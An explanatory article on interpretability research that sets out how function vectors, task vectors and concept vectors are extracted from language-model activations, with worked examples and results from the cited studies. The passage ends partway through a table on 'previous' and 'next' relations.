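# Function vectors and concept vectors: how language models store tasks and concepts in their activations

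## What is a steering vector, and how does a task differ from a concept?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's activations to change its output. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into a prediction. Steering does not change the model's weights, which are set during training. Researchers have used steering vectors to strengthen or suppress refusals, shift sentiment and make a model carry out small tasks.

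Function vectors and concept vectors are two kinds of steering vector. Each is a sum of outputs from selected attention heads, which are components inside the model's layers. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). These vectors make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson introduced concept vectors in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), after finding that function vectors change with the layout of the question.

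### One prompt, from tokens to answer

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", most people would answer "dirty", and so would a capable language model, although the prompt never mentions opposites.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are about ten here, counting the arrows and commas. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, which the layers change only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

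A layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back. Attention heads move information between positions. Suppose that one head, working at the final arrow, puts a weight of 0.6 on "cold" and 0.4 on "small". It multiplies the vectors at those two positions by a matrix, averages the results with these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream at the arrow. The heads in a layer run in parallel. GPT-J, the smallest model that Todd and colleagues studied, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in all. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120.

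For the last token, the whole update at layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where h is the residual stream, mₗ is the output of the MLP and aₗⱼ is the output of head j. The equation lists what a layer adds and leaves out the order in which it does so (in many models the MLP works on a vector to which the heads have already added their outputs).

At the start, the residual stream at the last arrow holds little more than the embedding of an arrow, and the same arrow also follows "hot" and "big". The information that the query is "clean" and that the earlier pairs were opposites must come from earlier positions. Only attention heads move information between positions, so Todd and colleagues restricted their search for task information to the heads. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.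 A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

In-context learning (ICL) is performing a task inferred from examples in the prompt, such as hot–cold and big–small for the antonym task, with no change to the model's weights. A prompt with a few examples is few-shot. The bare query "clean →" is zero-shot, and "tidy", "cleaned" and the French "propre" would all be reasonable answers. Todd and colleagues took queries from six tasks, all of which GPT-J had answered correctly after ten examples, and posed them again without examples. Accuracy was only 5.5% because the prompts didn't indicate which task to do, although the model was able to do all six.

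### Adding a vector

Since the residual stream is a sum, anyone with access to a model's internals can add one more term to it:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Researchers add the vector at a chosen layer, and in most experiments with function and concept vectors they add it at the last token. Later layers process the altered activation as they would any other. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever one component adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

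Researchers have found v in several ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces early work to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 started from random vectors and optimised them until the model produced a target sentence. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a method now widely used, the difference in means, which takes the average activations over prompts that show some feature and subtracts the average over prompts that lack it. Function and concept vectors are computed without this subtraction, and they differ from each other in which heads are chosen.

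A toy model with a two-number residual stream shows the arithmetic. Its vocabulary has only two words, and its output matrix takes the first number as the score for "room" and the second as the score for "dirty". After the zero-shot prompt "clean →", the stream is h = (2, 1), so softmax gives "dirty" a probability of 27%. Adding v = (0.6, 0.8) with α = 10 moves the stream to (8, 9) and raises the probability of "dirty" to 73%.

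The toy example is unrealistic because it adds the vector just before the output, where the vector can only promote the same word every time. An antonym vector has to produce "dirty" after "clean" and "slow" after "fast", so it has to be added at an earlier layer, where the remaining layers can still combine it with the query. Todd and colleagues therefore describe a function vector as triggering a procedure in the model rather than performing the task itself. The vector's strength also matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that weak injections often had no visible effect and that very strong ones often made the model produce garbled text.

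To compare two vectors, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so α doesn't affect it. The vectors v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For v and w = (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Adding 10w to h would give (10, −5) and make "dirty" very unlikely.

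In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of around 0.016 in size, so 0.5 would be a strong resemblance. But activations are not random directions. If every prompt in a collection contributes some shared component, every pair of vectors from it will look alike. A cosine is therefore most informative when compared with another, such as the cosine between vectors from prompts that share a layout but differ in the relation.

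### A relation is not yet a task

"Antonym" names a relation between words, such as hot and cold or clean and dirty. Opiełka and colleagues use "concept" to mean a relational concept, which is a mapping of this kind between entities. The relation alone doesn't determine the correct next token, which also depends on the form of the question, as three versions of the same query show.

| Input format | Query | Correct output | Source of the answer |
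| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, English | clean → | dirty | the model has to produce it |
| Open-ended, French | propre → | sale | the model has to produce it |
| Multiple choice | clean: (a) loud (b) dirty (c) early (d) flat | b | one of the options in the prompt |

The relation is the same in every row, but there are three tasks: answer with the English antonym, answer with the French antonym, and pick the letter of the antonym. Multiple choice differs from the open-ended versions because the model has to compare the options and then name a label instead of a word. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) record five attributes of each dataset: the concept, the question type, the response type, whether the answer already appears in the prompt, and the language of the answer. For multiple-choice antonyms they leave the language blank, since a letter is neither English nor French. Someone who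 knows the answer to an exam question but not the "abcd" format for giving it, a case they also mention, has the concept but cannot do the task.

This makes it possible to say what an abstract representation of "antonym" would be. Let x be a prompt that expresses the relation, let f(x) be the model's internal representation of that prompt, and let t be any change to the prompt that preserves the relation, such as a change of language or a switch to multiple choice. The 2025 paper defines conceptual invariance as

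f(t(x)) = f(x) for every such t.

When t is a change of input format, this is format invariance. A function that returned the same vector for every prompt would satisfy the equation, so a good representation must also differ between relations, such as antonyms and synonyms. Researchers must decide which changes preserve the relation, which is sometimes debatable. Opiełka and colleagues count English-to-French and German-to-Spanish as two versions of one concept, "translation", but another researcher might see two relations. In practice, no activations satisfy the equation exactly, so experiments measure how close they come.

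The natural contrast is equivariance, where the representation changes along with the input in a systematic way. Image recognition has a familiar example. If a cat moves to the left of a picture, a map of where its edges lie moves left too (equivariance), while the label "cat" stays put (invariance). For prompts, imagine a model with these representations:

| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
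| Antonym | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Synonym | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Switching to multiple choice rotates each vector by 90 degrees. The two antonym vectors have a cosine of 0, so the representation is not at all invariant. But antonym and synonym still point in opposite directions within each column, so the information about the relation is still there. A cosine near zero between formats therefore rules out invariance but doesn't show that the concept is absent. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses "equivariance" for function vectors in a looser sense than the one illustrated in this table. It means that the vector's effect follows the format of the prompts it came from, and the paper does not claim that one fixed rotation links the formats.

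### Names with more than one meaning

"Task vector" originally referred to a difference between weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Ilharco and colleagues, takes a trained model, trains it further on one task and subtracts the old weights from the new: τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Adding τ to the original weights gives back the further-trained model. The term is still used this way, for example in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, gave the same name to a vector in the activations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes that vector as the hidden state at the last arrow of a few-shot prompt. From here on, "task vector" refers to the activation vector, since that is the meaning relevant to function vectors.

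The term "concept vector" has several meanings. Opiełka and colleagues use it for a sum of outputs from attention heads that respond similarly to the same relation in any input format, and the sections below follow their usage. Elsewhere it often means a direction obtained by subtracting activations on contrasting inputs, as in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). It can also mean the direction for a single topic word. Lindsey made such vectors for 50 words by recording a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average over other words. When he added the vector for "dust" at high strength, the model began to talk about specks of dust. By contrast, adding a vector for the relation "antonym" to a prompt about "clean" should make the model favour "dirty", without needing to produce the word "antonym". Applying results about topic-word vectors to relations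 therefore requires further evidence.

### Causing a task and representing a concept

A function vector, which makes a model do a task, can work even in prompts that look nothing like the ones it came from. This makes it natural to assume that the vector also represents the concept behind the task, and Opiełka and colleagues point out that researchers often do.

However, showing that a vector causes a task requires different evidence from showing that it represents a concept. Researchers test whether a vector causes behaviour by adding it to the residual stream and checking whether the right answer becomes more probable. To test whether it represents a relation independently of format, they extract it from several formats and check whether the results agree. A vector could raise the probability of "dirty" but be specific to open-ended English questions, or it could be nearly identical in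 all three formats but not affect the output because no later layer uses it. If one vector both causes the task and represents the concept, the antonym vectors from open-ended English prompts and multiple-choice prompts should point in nearly the same direction, and either should work in place of the other.

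## How are task vectors and function vectors made?

In 2023, two groups independently found that they could take activations from a few-shot prompt, insert them into a different prompt and get the model to do the same task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson made their task vectors by copying the whole residual stream at one position. Todd and colleagues instead made function vectors by finding the attention heads that supply the task information and summing their outputs.

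### Task vectors: compressing the examples into one state

A model that continues "apple → red, lime → green, corn →" with "yellow" might be comparing corn with apple and lime directly, as a nearest-neighbour method would, without ever representing the rule "name the colour". Or it might extract the rule from the examples, hold it as a vector and apply it to whatever query comes next. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* expresses the idea of a stored rule as

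T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where T is the model, S is the set of examples and x is the query. A is a "learning algorithm" that compresses the examples into the vector θ, and f applies the rule in θ to the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed that both parts happen at the final arrow, where the early layers compute θ and the remaining layers use it.

For the equation to hold, θ must not depend on the query, and f must not look back at the examples. An ordinary run guarantees neither, because every layer can attend to the whole prompt. The researchers therefore split the computation into two runs:

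1. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ. It can't contain anything about corn.
2. They gave the model only "corn →" and, at layer L, overwrote the state at the arrow with θ. The remaining layers had no examples to attend to, so any information about the rule had to come from θ.

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with one saved from another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but accuracy was poor. They chose the layer L by trying different layers on a development set, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer regardless of model size.

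They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers. Patching in θ preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt, while the bare queries alone reached only 10–20%. Some of the results for LLaMA 13B show how much this varied:

| Task | Bare query | Bare query with task vector | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
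| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonym | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Replacing the examples with a single vector at one position loses almost no accuracy on the capitals task. It loses a quarter of the accuracy on French-to-English translation, so the vector is a less complete substitute for the examples there.

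If θ represents the task, it should also change little when the examples change. The researchers made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

They also tested what happens when the examples and the vector conflict. When the prompt contained examples of putting verbs into the past tense and they patched in a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter examples and a vector for capitalising, it capitalised 77% of the time. The later layers could have attended to the examples, but the output mostly followed the vector. This is fairly good evidence against the nearest-neighbour account, at least for tasks this simple.

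Patching is weaker evidence about what θ contains. It replaces the whole activation at the arrow, so θ may carry much besides the task, including traces of the dummy query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson also say that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

### Function vectors: finding the heads that matter

Todd and colleagues first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the state in a zero-shot prompt instead of overwriting that state. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. But much of what the residual stream holds may have nothing to do with antonyms, so they tried to isolate the contributions that matter for the task.

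They began with 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples laid out as questions and answers. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For head j in layer ℓ, they recorded the output at the last token of each prompt and took the mean:

āₗⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

Here Pₜ is the set of correct prompts for task t. The prompts have different examples and queries, so averaging tends to cancel what is specific to each prompt and keep what they share.

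Next they needed prompts in which the model would struggle to work out the task. They shuffled the answers among the examples, giving prompts such as "hot → small, big → slow, fast → cold, clean →". The words and the layout are still there, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relation. They ran the model on such a prompt p̃ and replaced the output of one head with its mean from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, y:

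CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

The two runs differ only in this replacement, so any change in the probability is an effect of that head's output. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over tasks:

AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

T is now the set of tasks, and the inner sum runs over P̃ₜ, the shuffled prompts for task t. Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task and 18 tasks for GPT-J. They left out tasks on which the model did no better than always giving the most common answer, even with ten correct examples in the prompt.

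Suppose that there were only two tasks, with two shuffled prompts each. The probabilities for one head might look like this (all of them are invented):

| Task | Right answer | Probability before patching | Probability after patching | CIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | dirty | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Antonym | slow | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Country to capital | Paris | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
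| Country to capital | Tokyo | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The head's mean effect is 0.08 on antonyms and 0.02 on capitals, so its AIE is 0.05. Another head with a mean effect of 0.10 on antonyms and −0.02 on capitals would have an AIE of 0.04. It would rank lower, even though it helps more on antonyms, because averaging across tasks favours heads that help on many of them.

Todd and colleagues scored every head and kept those with the highest AIE. For GPT-J they used the top 10 of 448, because adding more heads helped little on most tasks. For larger models they kept roughly the same proportion, about 2%, which meant 100 of 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's top heads are mostly in its early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" in "hot → cold"), where one would expect to find information about the task.

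The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' mean outputs:

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ(t), summed over the selected heads

The set of heads is the same for every task, so an antonym vector and a capitals vector differ only in the averages being summed. No step involves training. The sum combines outputs from different layers, which Todd and colleagues justify by pointing out that every head adds to the same residual stream and that nearby layers share roughly the same vector space.

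This method patches one head at a time, so it could overlook heads that matter only in combination. It selects heads for their effect on the answer, without checking whether a head's output stays the same when the question takes another form.

### What function vectors can do

Todd and colleagues average most of their results over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added each function vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, 15 in GPT-NeoX and 26 in Llama 2 70B).

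| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with function vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages are the same in the 2023 preprint and in the version published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so GPT-J's 57.5% is the share of those queries that it also answers correctly with the vector. When Todd and colleagues dropped this restriction for GPT-J, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and barely changed on the rest. Their scoring is a little lenient because an answer several tokens long counts as correct if its first token is right.

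Accuracy with shuffled examples is much higher even before the vector is added, presumably because the prompt still shows what kind of answer to give. For instance, a list of countries matched with the wrong capitals still shows that the answers should be capitals. The zero-shot columns are the harder test because the vector has to supply everything the examples would have.

The averages cover tasks with very different results. In another of the paper's experiments with GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities, with antonyms at 48.2%. Todd and colleagues also tried 34 further tasks, where zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. So the method isn't limited to the six tasks, but results on those six somewhat overstate how well it works in general.

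Building the vector from selected attention heads also worked better than averaging the whole residual stream. Adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks to 57.5%, compared with 9.5% for the residual stream average. With shuffled examples the gap was smaller, 90.8% against 79.5%.

Todd and colleagues got the 9.5% by adding an average to whatever was already in the stream. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson overwrote the stream at a layer they had chosen for its accuracy, so the 9.5% isn't a score for their task vectors. Their patched states raised GPT-J's accuracy on capital cities from 19% to 72%. The two papers used different data and scoring, so the results don't show whether a well-placed task vector is better or worse than a function vector.

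### Why the vector has to go in early

Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers. When Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, the effect dropped to almost nothing, most sharply in the largest models. This suggests that components in the middle layers have to process the vector first. A vector that directly raised the scores of certain output words should also work in late layers, because the residual stream would carry it to the output from any layer.

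Antonyms give a separate argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that the vector v were simply a fixed step from a word to its opposite, in the space where the model represents words. Then

big + v = small and small + v = big.

If adding the same vector v turned "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big", then 2v would be zero, so v would be zero and the two words would be the same point. No fixed step can therefore turn each word into its opposite. Yet a single antonym function vector works in both directions, so the later layers must combine it with the query in a more complex way than adding a fixed step.

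Neither argument identifies the components that do this work, so the procedure that the vector triggers remains unexplained.

### New templates and ordinary sentences

All of these vectors came from prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. To see whether the vectors depended on this layout, Todd and colleagues tested them on GPT-J with 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …", "x: … f(x): …" and a plain arrow. Adding the vectors raised accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% in zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% in prompts with shuffled examples.

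They describe this as similar to the results with the original layout. That is generous, since the zero-shot average is 17.5 points lower and the results varied much more, but most of the effect survives. However, the 20 templates differ only in their labels and punctuation, and the model always has to produce the same answer as before, in the same language. None of them uses multiple choice or switches to French, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of format invariance that matters for separating a task from a concept.

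Todd and colleagues also tested the antonym vector in ordinary sentences. They replaced x with a word in a prompt such as 'The word "x", means' and let GPT-J write five more tokens, adding the vector at the end of the prompt and at each new token. They counted a trial as a success if the right antonym appeared anywhere in those five tokens.

| Start of the sentence | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
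| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

In the last row, the correct completion is a synonym, but the model gave an antonym more than half of the time. The vector can therefore override an instruction in the text as well as supply a missing one. Other vectors had similar effects. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours", and in another case it gave the French word and then continued the sentence in French. The vector evidently encoded something broader than one-word translation.

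### Function vectors from instructions

A prompt can specify a task with instructions instead of examples. "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt" should get the same answer as a list of countries and capitals that ends with Egypt. If a function vector represents the task itself, vectors made from instructions and from examples should come from mostly the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

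A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, was given examples of each task and wrote many instructions for it. For antonyms, one was "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite". The five instructions that worked best for the model under study were kept, and each attention head's output was averaged over 100 prompts that the model under study answered correctly.

The patching step needed a new kind of corrupted prompt, because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with text of about the same length and probability that gave no information about the task. They used random-looking strings of tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles and instructions for other tasks. The choice made little difference to which heads scored highest, so they averaged the effects over all three, took the top 20 heads and summed their mean outputs as before.

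In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Written instructions worked much better. With them in the prompt, the two instruction-tuned Llama models that Davidson and colleagues focused on, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 83% and 85%. The vectors worked less well in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did especially badly. This may be partly because every vector was added a third of the way through the model, while the best layer for instruction vectors in this model was nearer the middle.

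They also made example-based vectors for the same models, and Todd and colleagues' method again worked well on shuffled prompts, in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that did not exist in 2023. But the heads mostly differed:

| Model | Top heads for each kind of vector | Heads in both sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base and instruction-tuned | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 20 | 4 |

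Two random sets of 20 heads from these models would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But most heads that matter for examples are not among the top heads for instructions.

In the four Llama models, the top heads for examples also had larger effects than the top heads for instructions. Each top example head raised the probability of the right answer by about 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 points for each top instruction head. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that models spread the processing of instructions over more heads.

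The researchers then mixed the two methods, choosing attention heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. All the mixed vectors did worse than the unmixed ones. The drop was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. If both kinds of prompt relied on one shared mechanism, it shouldn't matter much which kind was used to find the heads.

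Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually worked better than adding either alone, which might mean that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice was sometimes just as good, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector.

The function vector depends on how the researcher presented the task, even when the right answer is the same, so it is harder to think of it as the model's single representation of that task. Davidson and colleagues note that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists. A search based on AIE would miss any head that responded similarly to every presentation of a task but had little direct effect on the answer.

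## How are concept vectors made?

Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for a concept vector by checking whether each head's outputs were alike for prompts that share a relation, even when one prompt was open-ended and the other was multiple choice. They did not consider the head's effect on the answer.

The method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. Researchers record a brain region's response to each of a set of stimuli, measure how much the responses to each pair differ, and compare those differences with the ones a hypothesis predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Opiełka and colleagues used prompts as the stimuli and attention heads in place of brain regions.

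### Scoring a head

For each head, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts and arrange the results in a matrix.
3. Build a second matrix, the design matrix, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair. The format plays no part in it.
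4. Take the entries below the diagonal of both matrices and compute Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between them.

The result is the head's concept score:

Concept-RSA(aₗⱼ) = ρ(similarity matrix of aₗⱼ, design matrix)

The entries above the diagonal repeat those below it, and the diagonal only compares each prompt with itself. Spearman's correlation replaces the values with their ranks before correlating them. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations for RSA because a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs are more alike but not by how much.

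A worked example needs only four short prompts, adapted here from a conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues. Each query would follow a solved example in the same format.

| Label | Relation | Format | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AO | antonym | open-ended | big → |
| AM | antonym | multiple choice | big → (a) small (b) smart |
| CO | category | open-ended | cat → |
| CM | category | multiple choice | cat → (a) animal (b) colour |

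Four prompts make six pairs. The similarities below are invented, for one head that groups prompts by relation and another that groups them by format:

| Pair | Design matrix | Concept head | Rank | Format head | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AO–AM | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| AO–CO | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| AO–CM | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| AM–CO | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| AM–CM | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
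| CO–CM | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The design matrix also needs ranks. Its four zeros share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and its two ones each get 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, which puts the same-relation pairs 2 above the average and the others 1 below it. Multiplying these deviations by the concept head's deviations and adding up gives

2 × (2.5 + 1.5) − 1 × (−0.5 − 1.5 − 2.5 + 0.5) = 12.

Dividing by √(17.5 × 12), which is about 14.5, gives a score of 0.83. For the format head, the same sum is

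2 × (−0.5 − 1.5) − 1 × (2.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 + 1.5) = −6,

and the score is −0.41. The score is negative because this head's most similar pairs, AO–CO and AM–CM, are pairs with different relations.

### What the score measures

The concept head scores 0.83 rather than 1, even though it separates the two relations perfectly. This is the highest possible score here, because the similarities all have different ranks while the design matrix contains only two values. With many prompts and k equally common relations, the highest possible score is about √(3(k − 1))/k. That is 0.87 for two relations, 0.82 for three and 0.61 for seven, so scores from studies with different numbers of relations can't be compared directly.

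It helps to translate the score into a frequency. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen same-relation pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-relation pair. If no two similarities are equal, then

ρ = ρ_max (2q − 1),

where ρ_max is the highest possible score. For the concept head q is 1, and for the format head it is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. A head with q = 0.5 scores zero.

Opiełka and colleagues would get the same ranking of heads from Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ_A, because they compare every head with the same design matrix, and in that case both statistics increase with q. The choice can matter when comparing different hypotheses. Nili and colleagues recommend τ_A, which counts how many pairs of values are in the same order in both matrices, when some of the hypotheses predict ties, as a matrix of zeros and ones does. Spearman's correlation tends to favour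 those hypotheses over more detailed ones.

A format head scores negative only because the small example has one prompt per combination of relation and format, so two prompts with the same relation always differ in format. The real datasets have 50 prompts per combination, so about a third of same-relation pairs share a format, as do about a third of the other pairs. A head that encoded only the format would therefore score close to zero on these datasets.

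The same feature of the data also produces positive scores for some heads that are not invariant. With seven relations in three formats, a head that recognised each combination of relation and format separately, treating open-ended antonyms and multiple-choice antonyms as unrelated, would still score about 0.20 out of a possible 0.61. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence of format invariance, much weaker than a score near the maximum.

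### From scores to vectors

Once every head has a score, Opiełka and colleagues rank the heads and sum the outputs of the top K. For prompt i, the concept vector is

CVᵢ = Σ aⁱₗⱼ, summed over the selected heads.

This gives one vector per prompt, which is useful for comparing prompts. To make a vector for steering, the researchers first average each head's output over the 50 prompts for one relation in one format.

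The 2026 paper, which appeared at ICLR, extended the 2025 experiments to more models and relations:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B |
| Relations used to choose heads | antonym, category, translation | antonym, category, translation, synonym, cause and effect, past tense, plural |
| Formats per relation | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts per relation and format | 50 | 50 (1,050 in all) |
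| Heads in a concept vector | 3 | 1 to 5, depending on the model |

The three formats used in 2026 were open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each open-ended prompt had five examples. Each multiple-choice prompt had only three, to keep it short. The 1,050 prompts form about 550,000 pairs, and each head's score depends on all of these pairs.

Most of the word pairs came from Todd and colleagues' datasets. GPT-4o generated the category and cause-and-effect pairs, such as "storm" and "flood", and the translation service DeepL supplied the French and Spanish versions. For the multiple-choice questions, Opiełka and colleagues drew three wrong options at random from the other answers in the same dataset. One antonym question offers "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal" for "unveil". The solved examples in the prompt illustrate that the answer should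 be an opposite, but a model could get this question right without knowing that, by picking the only word related to "unveil". High accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is therefore not good evidence that a model has understood the relation.

The procedure depends partly on the model's output. RSA ranks the heads, but in 2026 the researchers chose K for each model by testing which value gave the largest average steering effect on antonym prompts. The best values were 5 for the two large models, 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose "sum" is therefore the output of one of its 1,024 heads.

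Opiełka and colleagues point out that ranking heads on all relations at once could miss a head specialised in one of them. A head whose outputs were nearly identical for all antonym prompts, but followed no pattern for the other six relations, would score only about 0.09 out of 0.61. The method finds general-purpose heads. Antonyms could also have a dedicated head, which a separate analysis for each relation would reveal.

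### How invariant are the vectors?

In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 experiments, concept vectors for the same relation had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 when the prompts were in different languages and 0.7 when one prompt was open-ended and the other multiple choice. Vectors for different relations were less similar, so the high values are not just due to a component that every prompt shares. The heads with the highest scores were in the early and middle layers.

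The best head scored 0.75 out of a possible 0.82 on the three relations, which means a same-relation pair was more similar than a different-relation pair about 96% of the time. A head that grouped prompts by relation only within a single format would have scored about 0.27, so this head must also have grouped them across formats.

Invariance depends on the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, Llama 3.1 70B's concept vectors clustered by the prompts' surface features, much as function vectors do. With two, they clustered mostly by relation, much as they did with five. The concept score and the model's average accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off. A single example is often ambiguous ("big → small" could illustrate opposites or just words for size), which would explain why the second has the largest effect. But the parallel rise does not show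 that a clearer concept vector causes better answers, because additional examples could improve both independently.

More examples could make new heads contribute or strengthen the signal in the same ones. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found mostly strengthening on a different task, continuing three-word patterns such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads with the largest causal effects were largely the same with one example as with ten, but their effects grew up to eightfold. Wessel measured effects on the answer rather than similarities between outputs, so concept heads may behave differently.

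### The right concept with the wrong answer

Opiełka and colleagues also compared concept vectors from 168 open-ended prompts that the model answered correctly with vectors from 132 that it got wrong. They excluded multiple choice because accuracy there was above 90%, which left too few errors to compare. The model sometimes formed an accurate concept vector even when its answer was wrong. They therefore describe concept vectors as feature detectors, which identify the relation in the early and middle layers whether or not later layers use it.

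This result is useful, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model failed to do the task, because the scoring accepted only one answer per query. If the expected antonym of "bright" is "dark", a model that answers "dull" has still given an opposite, and its concept vector is probably right. Opiełka and colleagues list ambiguous answers and uncertainty about particular words as possible causes of the errors. Answers of the wrong kind, such as a synonym or a French translation in place of the antonym, would be better evidence that later layers didn't use the concept.

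### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 paper also tested two more abstract relations, "previous" and "next". Each had three versions:

| Version | Example for "next" | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item in a list | Monday → Tuesday | the model has to recall the order |
| Letter beside a star | . a c . * b . d → b | the prompt |
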